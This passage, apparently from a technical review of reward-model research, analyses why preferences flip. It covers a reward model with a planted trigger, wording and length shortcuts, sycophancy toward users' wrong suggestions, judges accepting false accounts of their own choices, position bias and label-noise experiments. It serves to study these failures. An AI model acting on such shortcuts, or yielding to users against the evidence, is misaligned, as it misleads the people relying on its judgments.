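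The paraphrase flips look more like near-ties. In the model with the planted trigger, suppressing 200 randomly chosen features reversed 35% of these flips, the same share as suppressing the selected features. For flips after appended phrases, suppressing the random features reversed 27%, compared with 50% for the selected ones. The random suppression flipped only 13% of the unedited pairs that the model had ranked correctly, so the paraphrased pairs were probably much closer to a tie in the model's scores.

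However, that closeness may result from the search, which stops rewriting once the margin reaches zero. A pair that began with a large margin could therefore end up just past zero after 15 rounds of small changes. Breaking down the flips by starting margin would help settle this, but the study does not do so. The study's explanation is that paraphrasing disturbs features closely tied to the text's meaning, but the results would also fit a model with many small preferences for particular words.

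### Rewording a robot's goal

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) control better for close calls in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*. They tested models that look at images of a robot attempting a task and score its progress from 1 to 5. They kept the images fixed and reworded the goal, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

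The benchmark contains 2,390 attempts and 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models screened the paraphrases for changes of meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, the models caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had flagged.

The team counted a contradiction when the same attempt scored 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. Rewrites that turned an action into a description of the end state, or the reverse, were generally the most disruptive. They produced contradictions on 16% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two smaller models trained specifically to score robots had rates of 9% and 11%.

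Random variation between runs cannot explain this, because scores varied much less across repeats of the same request (average standard deviation 0.09) than across paraphrases (0.52). But more paraphrases give a model more chances to contradict itself. In one test, Flash-Lite's rate rose from 12.5% with three paraphrases to 29% with 15.

Not all the contradictions are borderline cases. Jeung and colleagues repeated the count using only jumps between 1 and 5, which were rarer but still occurred in many of the general-purpose models. Being near the pass mark doesn't explain well why an attempt's score would jump across the whole scale. The result shows a real sensitivity to wording but doesn't identify the cue. It also concerns scores for single attempts, so it may not carry over to comparisons between two written responses.

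### Five cues, judged by models and people

Paraphrase tests measure any sensitivity to wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead tested five specific cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Each pair contains two versions of the same response, so there is no starting margin to control for, and the margin between them directly measures the effect of the edit.

The study's models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, but near-ties inflate that rate, more for some cues than for others. The table's shares of unanimous votes are inferred from the agreement scores and exclude ties and fully split votes. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. The last column shows how much the models' disagreement with the human majority changed after retraining.

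| Cue | Unanimous human votes | Change in disagreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 57% | −22.7 points |
| List formatting | 42% | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | 32% | −17.0 points |
| Flattery | 22% | +3.8 points |
| Length | 16% | −3.4 points |

For the retraining, the team added each cue to the rejected responses in 500 to 1,000 new examples, so that the cue marked the worse response. Only the changes for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would produce.

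Near-ties in people's votes can hide a successful correction of length bias. Retraining cut the models' preference for the longer response by about 15 points, bringing it closer to people's, but the models' disagreement with the majority hardly changed. We would expect this if people's votes on these pairs were mostly close to random.

Near-indifference explains the results for vagueness much less well. The models contradicted the majority human preference on more than half of those pairs, although people often agreed with one another, and retraining removed much of the models' disagreement with people. The human judgments call for caution, however. The questions required expertise, so three of the researchers judged these pairs, and knowing what the study was about may have made them more consistent and more critical of vague answers.

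Averaged over the five cues, having more of a cue correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. Near-ties may have weakened the first correlation, but near-indifference cannot explain the second, which requires a consistent leaning toward the cues. People also liked list formatting, an exception that the averages hide.

The models could have learned some of these leanings from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A logistic fit on each feature alone would add 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon.

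### Biases that a simple correction removes

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four strong, recent open reward models and one older open model based on DeBERTa. Most of their tests set a correct answer against an incorrect one, so near-ties in human preference are not a serious concern. They did not ask people to judge the edited answers.

The test for length bias used school maths problems and compared an incorrect solution with a correct one, then with a padded version of the correct one. The ordinary solutions averaged under 190 words and the padded ones 477. DeBERTa failed to distinguish the ordinary correct solutions from the incorrect ones, but it usually scored the padded correct solution higher than the incorrect one. Its scores barely depended on correctness, so length determined which solution it preferred.

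Several newer models had the opposite bias and ranked the correct solution below the incorrect one more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalised hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. Those two responses differ only in the hedge, so a consistent preference between them must come from it.

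Fein and colleagues corrected such biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the model's internal activity over padded answers and subtracted the average over ordinary ones. This gives a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity h for each new response:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The correction greatly reduced the length and hedging biases. It also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions, though not in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterward.

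Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The team kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the model followed a wrong suggestion, and how often it abandoned the right answer even when the user had suggested it.

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Abandoned the right answer after a right suggestion |
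|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 4.1% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 10.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 16.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 0.4% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 39.8% |

Random flips would occur about equally often in both columns, so the suggestions clearly pushed the margins toward the user's answer. But the flips may have occurred mostly where the margins were small, because a model can answer correctly by only a narrow margin. A neutral remark from the user would have been a useful control, as would a breakdown by starting margin. DeBERTa switched away from the right answer in 40% of cases even when the user supported that answer, so many of its correct answers were probably due to chance.

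The simple correction could not stop the models from following wrong suggestions without making them less responsive to right ones or causing other problems. Both kinds of agreement seem to lie along the same direction in the models' activity.

Fein and colleagues also found that scores correlated slightly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged about 0.1, with some individual values of 0.2 to 0.4. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the other tests provide, because it comes from natural responses rather than edited pairs, and a model's style may go together with better or worse answers.

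### What length corrections leave behind

A correction can pass the usual test and still leave a reward model biased. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a study by some of the same researchers, rechecked two published length corrections on five reward models. One correction fits a smooth curve to scores and lengths across many prompts, then subtracts the curve. It reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts.

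But reward models are used to rank responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four stronger models ended up favouring shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was larger than their original bias. This is probably because some prompts attract both longer and better answers, so a curve fitted across all prompts overestimates length bias and subtracts too much within each one. The correction by Fein and colleagues worked better and still improved the selected responses for four of the five models.

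*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a trade-off in earlier length corrections, which raised accuracy on pairs where length misleads the model but often lowered it on pairs where length points to the better response. A flip after such a correction may therefore be a new mistake, even if the model relied on length before.

Removing one cue can also give another more influence. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small language model against a Skywork reward model with an added penalty for length. Average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments). The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

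This kind of substitution should be easiest to see in near-ties. When two responses are almost equally good, even a small remaining preference for confidence or formatting can decide the ranking once length no longer does. A developer who retests only for length will miss it. The study surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough about other cues to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

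## Flips caused by the order of presentation

Reordering two responses cannot flip the preference of a reward model that scores each one separately, because neither score depends on the other response. Many developers also use language models as judges. A judge reads both responses in one prompt and picks the better one, so swapping their order can reverse its choice.

These flips still matter for reward models, because developers sometimes train reward models on judges' verdicts. The reward model's input doesn't include the order, so it can't learn to prefer whichever response came first. If the order was random, the judge's bias adds noise to the labels. If one system's responses usually came first, the reward model may learn to favour that system's style.

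*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 pairs each, with random sampling switched off. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping it changed 19 to 47 verdicts per model, so the flips were not random. Position affects these judges, but it could do so only when they have no preference, or it could override preferences they do have.

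### The case for indifference

In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue for the first reading. They studied what language models prefer, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and combined the answers from both orders. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the choices, with a separate mean and variance for each event and uncorrelated draws.

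On some pairs, a model gave the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" when option A was $3,000 and option B was a car, and again after the options swapped places. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000, and that it expressed this by answering "A" in a question with no tie option. On pairs without a confident preference, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

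The main evidence compares fitting the choices from a single order with fitting the average over both orders. If a model always answers "A" for a pair, its choices in a single order look like a firm preference for whichever event came first, but they average to an even split. Across a wide range of models, the averaged fits predicted held-out choices markedly better.

Position can also sway people who have no other basis for choosing. Wu cites a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

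If order flips do express indifference, averaging does little harm. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) finds that when undecided people have to choose and do so as if by tossing a fair coin, their answers don't distort the learned preferences in either direction.

### Position as a shortcut

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) attributes order-biased choices to "positional heuristics", which hide how a model weighs the options. In its tests, Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first option. On this reading, position is a cue that adds a fixed amount, b, to the value of one option.

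The car example fits this reading equally well. Suppose GPT-4o values the car slightly more than $3,000 but adds a bonus larger than that difference to whichever option is labelled "A". It will then answer "A" in both orders. If it values $10,000 above the car, and the car above $1,000, by more than the bonus, it will choose the $10,000 over the car and the car over the $1,000 in either order.

For a judge with no randomness, shortcut reliance and near-indifference predict the same verdicts. A judge that adds a bonus of b to the first option picks it unless the second is better by more than b. A judge that is indifferent when the options differ by b or less, and picks the first when indifferent, follows the same rule.

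A constant bonus for the response shown first also produces flips mainly at small gaps when the judge's answers vary. Let m be the gap in value between the better and worse responses, and b the bonus. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a position term, the log-odds of choosing the better response are m + b when it comes first and m − b when it comes second. The table uses b = 1 and one answer in each order.

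| Gap in value (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better response when it is first | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Chooses the better response when it is second | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| The two verdicts differ | 61% | 50% | 29% | 5% |
| Shift in log-odds between orders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At a gap of 0, "better" is just a label for one of the two responses. As the gap grows, the share of flips falls from 61% to 5%, although the effect of position stays the same. As with edited responses, flips that disappear when one response is clearly better do not prove that the model was indifferent on the closer pairs.

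The improved fit in *Utility Engineering* also doesn't show that a model that flips is indifferent, since averaging would also cancel the direction of a constant bonus for one position. The appendix compares averaging with no correction, but not with a fit that includes a position term. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison on four datasets of judges' verdicts and found that adding a position term for each judge lowered log loss on held-out verdicts by 14–23%. Their model does not assume that a judge who flips is indifferent.

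### What would separate the two readings

The last row of the table suggests testing the effect of position on clear pairs. If position adds a constant bonus, it should shift the log-odds by the same amount on clear pairs as on close ones. If it matters only when the judge is indifferent, the shift should disappear as the gap grows, and with m = 4 the judge would choose the better response 98% of the time in both orders, instead of 99% in one and 95% in the other.

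Distinguishing 99% from 95% by counting answers would take about 245 answers in each order. Reading the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" takes far fewer, when its developer makes them available. The effect is easy to miss from verdicts alone. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports that the same system won all ten reruns in either order, but notes that a consistent preference for that system could have hidden a position effect on near-ties.

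Another test, as with human annotators, is to offer a tie, which an indifferent judge should choose on the pairs it otherwise flips. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), judges always returned a tie for two identical answers, so they can recognise exact equality. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to questions about their preferences, and they did so in between 48% and 100% of cases. But "Depends" can mean that the model needs missing details to choose, so only "Equal Preference" clearly indicates indifference.

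### Position bias by quality gap

An early study, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023), had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers to 80 questions. When the answers came from Vicuna and ChatGPT, two systems of similar quality, swapping the order changed 46% of GPT-4's verdicts. When they came from Vicuna and the weaker Alpaca, it changed 5%. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 82.5% and 52.5%. The results suggest that position bias was too weak to overturn clear differences, an interpretation that attributes the flips to shortcut reliance.

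The win rates give a rough check on whether the bias was constant. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT 2.5% of the time when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, a shift of about 5.2 in log-odds. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 37.5% of the time when first and 90% when second, a shift of 2.7. With GPT-4 as the judge, the shift fell from 1.2 against ChatGPT to zero against Alpaca. The effect of position therefore seems to shrink when one answer is more clearly better, as the indifference reading predicts. However, each win rate pools 80 questions, and the shift would also be smaller if the gap between the two answers varied more from question to question in the Alpaca comparison.

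Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges in *Judging the Judges* and found that the judges were more consistent when the quality gap was larger, though with many exceptions. Part of this link comes from how the researchers measured the gap. They calculated win rates from the judges' own verdicts and counted every flip as a tie, so frequent flips guarantee a small measured gap. If a judge flips on 60% of pairs, for example, the win rate can be at most 20 percentage points from 50%.

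*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoided this problem by using human ratings. Six judges compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the readability flip rates for the quarter of pairs closest together by teachers' judgments and the quarter farthest apart. The last two columns give the share of all flips in which the judge chose the text shown first both times.

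| Judge | Flips, closest quarter | Flips, farthest quarter | Favoured first text, readability | Favoured first text, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral 3B | 30% | 8% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral 14B | 27% | 3% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma 4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 12B | 43% | 4% | 99% | 86% |

Brocai and Becker interpret flips on close pairs as indecision. The figures rule out random tie-breaking for most of the judges, because random choices would favour each position about equally. A constant bonus for one position is still possible, since it would also produce fewer flips on distant pairs.

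Four of the six judges favoured the first text on one task and the second on the other, so their bias cannot be a fixed preference for one position. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) also found that the position effect varied significantly with the feature a judge was asked to compare. This variation does not separate indifference from shortcut reliance, because an indifferent judge's default answer and a positional shortcut might both change with the question.

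Gemma 4B's flips are the hardest to explain as indifference. It flipped on more than half of the pairs that teachers found most different, always in favour of the first text. Yet the ranking built from all its verdicts correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69, so it could evidently tell easy texts from hard ones. Its flips on those pairs are errors, whether it was indifferent to differences that teachers saw clearly or its bias toward the first text often outweighed the differences it detected.

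Flips on clear pairs are also a more useful warning sign than flips on close ones. Across the twelve combinations of judge and task, the correlation between a judge's consistency and how well its ranking matched the human one was 0.90 for the quarter of pairs farthest apart and 0.25 for the closest quarter.

Shaik and colleagues' results complicate both readings. If position added the same bonus b in every pair, a judge's margin in one order would predict which verdicts flip in the other, namely those where the option with the bonus leads by less than 2b. Indifference also predicts flips at small margins. But predicting flips from the margin, the judge's stated confidence, its choice and the lengths of the responses together gave an area under the ROC curve of only 0.51–0.78, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.62–0.85. The effect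 of position may therefore vary from pair to pair. Or the margin may have come too late to measure closeness, because the judges wrote brief reasoning before their verdicts, and that reasoning may already have determined the answer.

### Estimating position and length together

A position term has been part of the Bradley–Terry family for decades; *DIAL* (2026) traces its version to Davidson and Beaver's work of 1977. If A is the first response, the model in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* is

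log-odds of choosing A = θA − θB + γ + u + βL + λA − λB.

θ is the ability of the system that wrote each response, γ is the average position effect, and u is one judge's deviation from that average. L is the standardised difference in length, and λ is the judge's affinity for a system, in this case one from its own model family. The study fitted the model to judgments from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversations. The last column below gives each estimate's effect on an otherwise even choice.

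| Term | Estimate | Effect on an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| Position (γ) | −0.165 | First response wins 46% |
| Length (β), per standard deviation | +0.163 | Longer response wins 54% |
| Same-family affinity (λ) | +0.411 | Own family's response wins 60% |
| Standard deviation of u across judges | 0.337 | – |

The 95% interval for length runs from 0.058 to 0.268. The printed interval for position runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, although the study describes the effect as confirmed. The position estimate lies exactly midway between −0.253 and −0.076, so the upper limit may be missing a minus sign. Judges also differ widely in their position effects. A judge one standard deviation above the average would choose the first of two equal responses 54% of the time, compared with 38% for a judge one standard deviation below it.

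Even a small position effect can change a ranking if the presentation order is unbalanced. In the MT-Bench data, the model claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, which helped it. Liu and colleagues found that a fit without a position term ranked claude-v1 above GPT-4. Adding the term put GPT-4 first, which agreed with human votes.

Balancing the order removes this advantage but leaves another distortion. Let D be the share of equal pairs on which a judge picks the first response, minus the share on which it picks the second. Liu and colleagues show that, near equal quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the judge's fitted sensitivity by about

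1 − D².

A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so averaging its choices over both orders gives a fitted sensitivity of only 36% of the true value. The bias puts the judge on a flatter part of the choice curve in each order, so the average is flatter too. In one dataset, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity after averaging was 54% of the estimate from a fit with a position term, though the median across 15 judges was 93%.

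Averaging can therefore make a position-biased judge look more indifferent than it is, which affects later uses of the method in *Utility Engineering*. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) measures how far a model's fitted choice probabilities lie from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 100. Training Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents lowered its score from 65.3 to 33.4. The paper treats the fall as damage to the model's preferences, but a stronger position bias could also lower the score without changing the preferences.

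### Telling a model that it chose the other response

If order flips come from weak preferences, other irrelevant changes should reverse the same verdicts. Wu tried one such change by adapting the choice-blindness experiment to language models. Fifteen models chose between the responses in 200 HH-RLHF pairs and explained their choices. In the next message, Wu told each model that it had chosen the other response and asked what made that response stronger.

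Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4–33%. The models could still see their earlier reasoning, so some may have just checked the text. When Wu had them give only a letter as their first answer, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Wu also reports that models yielded more often when their initial preference was "weak", meaning that the model had picked the response that the human annotator rejected. A model can firmly prefer such a response. The result therefore shows that models yielded more often when they disagreed with the dataset's labels, but it doesn't directly show that they did so when they were nearly indifferent.

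In another condition, the message stated the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Unless the models were close to indifferent on nearly every pair, this pressure must have overturned some clear preferences too. A better test of weak preferences would first show every pair in both orders, then check whether the pairs that flip are also the ones where models accept a false account of their choice.

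## Experiments that corrupt the labels

Ordinary preference data doesn't show which labels are wrong, so researchers can swap a known share of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, train a reward model on the result, and compare it with one trained on the original labels.

### Random swaps in HH-RLHF

In the last experiment of *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and left the labels on 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Swapping a given share of the labels at random has the same effect as a lapse rate twice as high. For each condition, Wu trained a reward model built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) five times and one built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) three times.

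DeBERTa's average margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at about 33%. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The table gives DeBERTa's loss of accuracy and the share of test pairs it ranked differently from the clean model. The last two columns, calculated from the others, split the changed rankings into those that contradict the test label and those that match it.

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Rankings changed | Changed to wrong | Changed to right |
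|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% | 31% | 13% |

At 10%, almost as many rankings changed for the better as for the worse. We would expect this if most of the changes were on pairs where the clean model was close to guessing. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two clean models trained with different random seeds.

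Wu concludes that accuracy is a poor alarm for corrupted labels. But steady accuracy is also what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If a share p of people prefer response A, and a share s of labels are swapped at random, the share of labels for A becomes

(1 − s)p + s(1 − p).

The preference rate after swapping stays on the same side of 50% for any s below 50%, so with enough data the ranking survives and only the margin shrinks. For a pair with a 90% preference, swapping 10% of labels lowers the best margin from 2.20 to 1.52. The best margin halves when 15% of labels are swapped for a pair with a 95% preference, and when 25% are swapped for a near-tie. DeBERTa's margins halved at 16%, which is within this range. Gemma's halved at 33%, which is above it, so they shrank less than they should have given the swapped labels.

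*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, similarly reports that making half of the labels arbitrary lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. With binary labels, that would be equivalent to swapping only 25% of them.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

To see whether the smaller margins matter in use, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts with another Gemma model. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and a clean reward model graded the selections. Selecting with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, to about zero at 50%.

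The zero is unsurprising, since labels swapped half the time contain no information about quality. The decline at lower rates is more informative, but the comparison favours the clean model because a clean model also did the grading. Any length bias the grader learned from HH-RLHF would count as quality.

Wu also stresses that the highest score rose with the number of candidates for every reward model, even the one trained on pure noise. This is expected whatever the scores measure, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32. A developer who watched only the reward model's own scores therefore couldn't tell whether selection was working.

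### How noise can strengthen a length cue

Wu reports that the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% swaps. However, the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely length and score follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their rank order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.22 at both 10% and 20% swaps and 0.29 at 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%.

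If noise had shrunk the weight on every feature equally, the correlation would not have risen to 0.29, because multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't change a correlation. The model's response to length must have weakened less than its response to other qualities. Length is easy to detect, while correctness and tact take many examples to learn, so noisy labels may interfere more with learning those qualities.

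When 50% of the labels are swapped, they no longer favour longer responses, so a preference for length cannot come from them. It may come from the pretrained language model, whose internal activity already varies with length. The scores are so close together that their order reflects tiny differences.

Label noise can thus mimic two other causes of flips, because it can produce a reward model whose margins are small, as on near-ties, and whose scores follow length, as with a shortcut. An experimenter who tested only the trained model could not tell that random label errors were responsible. Whether harmless edits would flip more pairs depends on whether their effect on the margin shrinks too. In the earlier flip-probability formula, halving a margin of 1 raises the flip rate from 2% to 16% if rewording still moves the margin by 0.5, but leaves the rate unchanged if that movement also halves.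 Wu didn't test edited responses.

The length result also has limits, because Wu correlated scores with lengths across responses to different prompts. The corrections described earlier showed that such a correlation can differ from the bias within a prompt. Longer responses may also be better, so the correlation may partly reflect quality.

Label noise doesn't always seem to increase reliance on shortcuts. *PaTaRM* (2025) trains a reward model that judges responses against written criteria, and reports that the model's highest RewardBench score during training rose when 10–20% of labels were flipped. The paper attributes this to mild noise disrupting superficial patterns before the model can settle on them. That is possible, but random flips also weaken good evidence, and the highest score during training is a noisy basis for comparison.

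### Swapping the closest or the clearest pairs

Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by their margins. Swapping the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping the highest-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's rankings differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs after the low-margin swaps and 23% after the high-margin swaps, compared with 20% after random swaps. Wu infers that reward models learn disproportionately from low-margin pairs.

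The Bradley–Terry loss provides some basis for this. Each pair pushes the scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the chosen response. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the chosen response already leads by 2. However, labels on near-ties push in opposite directions about equally often, so most of their effect cancels.

A simple calculation predicts the opposite of Wu's result. If the true margins were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect model would agree with 67% of labels, roughly the accuracy of Wu's clean DeBERTa model. At the start of training, the closest 30% of pairs would supply about 2% of the net push toward the right ranking, and the clearest 30% would supply about 74%. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs would therefore barely matter, while reversing them on the clearest pairs would make the net push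 negative, and the model would learn to prefer worse responses.

The paper doesn't specify which model supplied the margins, or whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most opposed to the label. The second meaning doesn't help, because swapping those labels would make the data agree more with the model.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives close pairs a more limited role. Clear pairs determine the direction of the preference, because their labels are almost always right however large the margin is. The scale comes from close pairs, where the rate at which people choose the worse response shows how large a given difference seems to them. Reversing close pairs should therefore distort the margins more than the ranking, but the effect would be moderate. If the true margins had a standard deviation of 3, reversing the closest 30% of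 pairs would shrink the fitted margins by about a fifth.

Wu's targeted test is weak evidence for the value of near-ties until someone repeats it with clearly defined margins. It is even weaker evidence about how ordinary annotators behave. When people are nearly indifferent, their labels approach an even split, and swapping evenly split labels changes nothing on average. But swapping every label on a pair with a 60% preference turns it into a 40% preference, which inattention or indecision alone could not do.

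*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* simulates indecision more plausibly. It gives the correct label with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m/τ)), where m is the difference being judged and τ sets the amount of noise. For a difference of 0.5, raising τ from 1 to 4 lowers the share of correct labels from 62% to 53%, and no value of τ lowers it below 50%.

Systematically reversing labels better represents a software error or a cue that misleads many annotators in the same way. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test that flips labels according to response length so that the data favour shorter responses, which trains the reward model to use length as a shortcut.

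### Estimating a noise rate for each pair

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that the error rate varies from pair to pair, with ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement. Several training methods try to estimate that variation, including FA-DPO, a variant of DPO used in *When Human Preferences Flip*.

The method assumes that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that something then reverses the label with probability ε. If p is the probability that people truly prefer the labeled response, the probability of seeing that label is

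(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

This is the formula for random swaps, except that ε now differs between pairs. A logistic regression predicts ε from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit DPO scores. For each of these, the regression uses the average for the two responses and the absolute difference between them. The absolute difference in scores is the size of the margin. None of these features depends on which response the annotator chose.

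Training begins with ordinary DPO, so that the language model can partly distinguish better responses from worse ones. FA-DPO then alternates between updating the noise estimates for a number of batches with the language model fixed and updating the language model with the noise estimates fixed. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes the language model toward the labeled response. A negative number means that the pair pushes it toward the other response.

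| Model's probability for the labeled response | ε = 0 | ε = 25% | ε = 50% | ε = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.15 |

To test the method, the researchers built an artificial noise model from the same kinds of feature and flipped every label when its output exceeded 0.8. They adjusted it to flip between 10% and 40% of labels. The next table gives the results at 40%. Accuracy is measured on clean test pairs, and the win rate compares the trained model's responses with those it gave before preference training. ROPO, a method that can discard suspect pairs, had the next-best accuracy in every row.

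| Model and dataset | DPO accuracy | ROPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

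These are large gains, but the artificial errors followed a fixed rule based on features such as length, which a regression can learn. Real errors would be less predictable. The tests also contained few near-ties. The researchers removed UltraFeedback pairs with score gaps of 0.5 or less before flipping any labels, and the responses in HH_Golden differ so much that plain DPO reached 98.9% accuracy on clean data.

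These tests also did not use the margin to detect errors. When the researchers flipped labels, they limited the noise estimator to length features. They used all the features only on data without added flips. There, Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate stayed at about 67%. That comparison also excluded test pairs with small score gaps.

### Mistaking a near-tie for an error

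*When Human Preferences Flip* says that a noise rate of 50% indicates inherent ambiguity, and that giving such pairs zero weight filters out "low-margin samples". This confuses the noise rate, ε, with p, the probability that the annotator chooses a given response. In a near-tie, p is close to 50%, but the label may still record the annotator's choice perfectly (ε = 0). At a noise rate of 50%, the label is unrelated to the annotator's choice, even if the annotator strongly preferred one response.

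The labels can't correct the confusion. When p is 50%, the formula gives 50% for every value of ε, so near-ties provide no evidence about their noise rate. The method's proof that the noise estimates converge assumes that p stays a minimum distance from 50%. For near-ties, the regression must extrapolate from clearer pairs. If errors among those pairs are more common at smaller margins, the regression will predict the highest noise rates for near-ties, and the method will remove or even reverse their labels.

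Luo and colleagues show how little any method can learn from one label. Suppose that the true margin d is known and that correct and swapped labels are equally common. The lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a label favors the lower-reward response is 50% for an exact tie, 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Estimates of a dataset's noise may therefore include close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* flags nearly half the labels in one public dataset as noisy. If half the labels were wrong at random, a reward model could learn nothing from the dataset, so some of the flagged pairs are probably close calls.

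Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, flags a label only if the model's preference contradicts it by more than a set amount. In simulations with errors only on pairs with margins of at least 3.5, it found 95% of the errors and flagged 0.8% of the correct labels. With a real language model and randomly flipped labels, it found about 30% of the errors and flagged 11–13% of the correct labels, which made up at least half of its flags.

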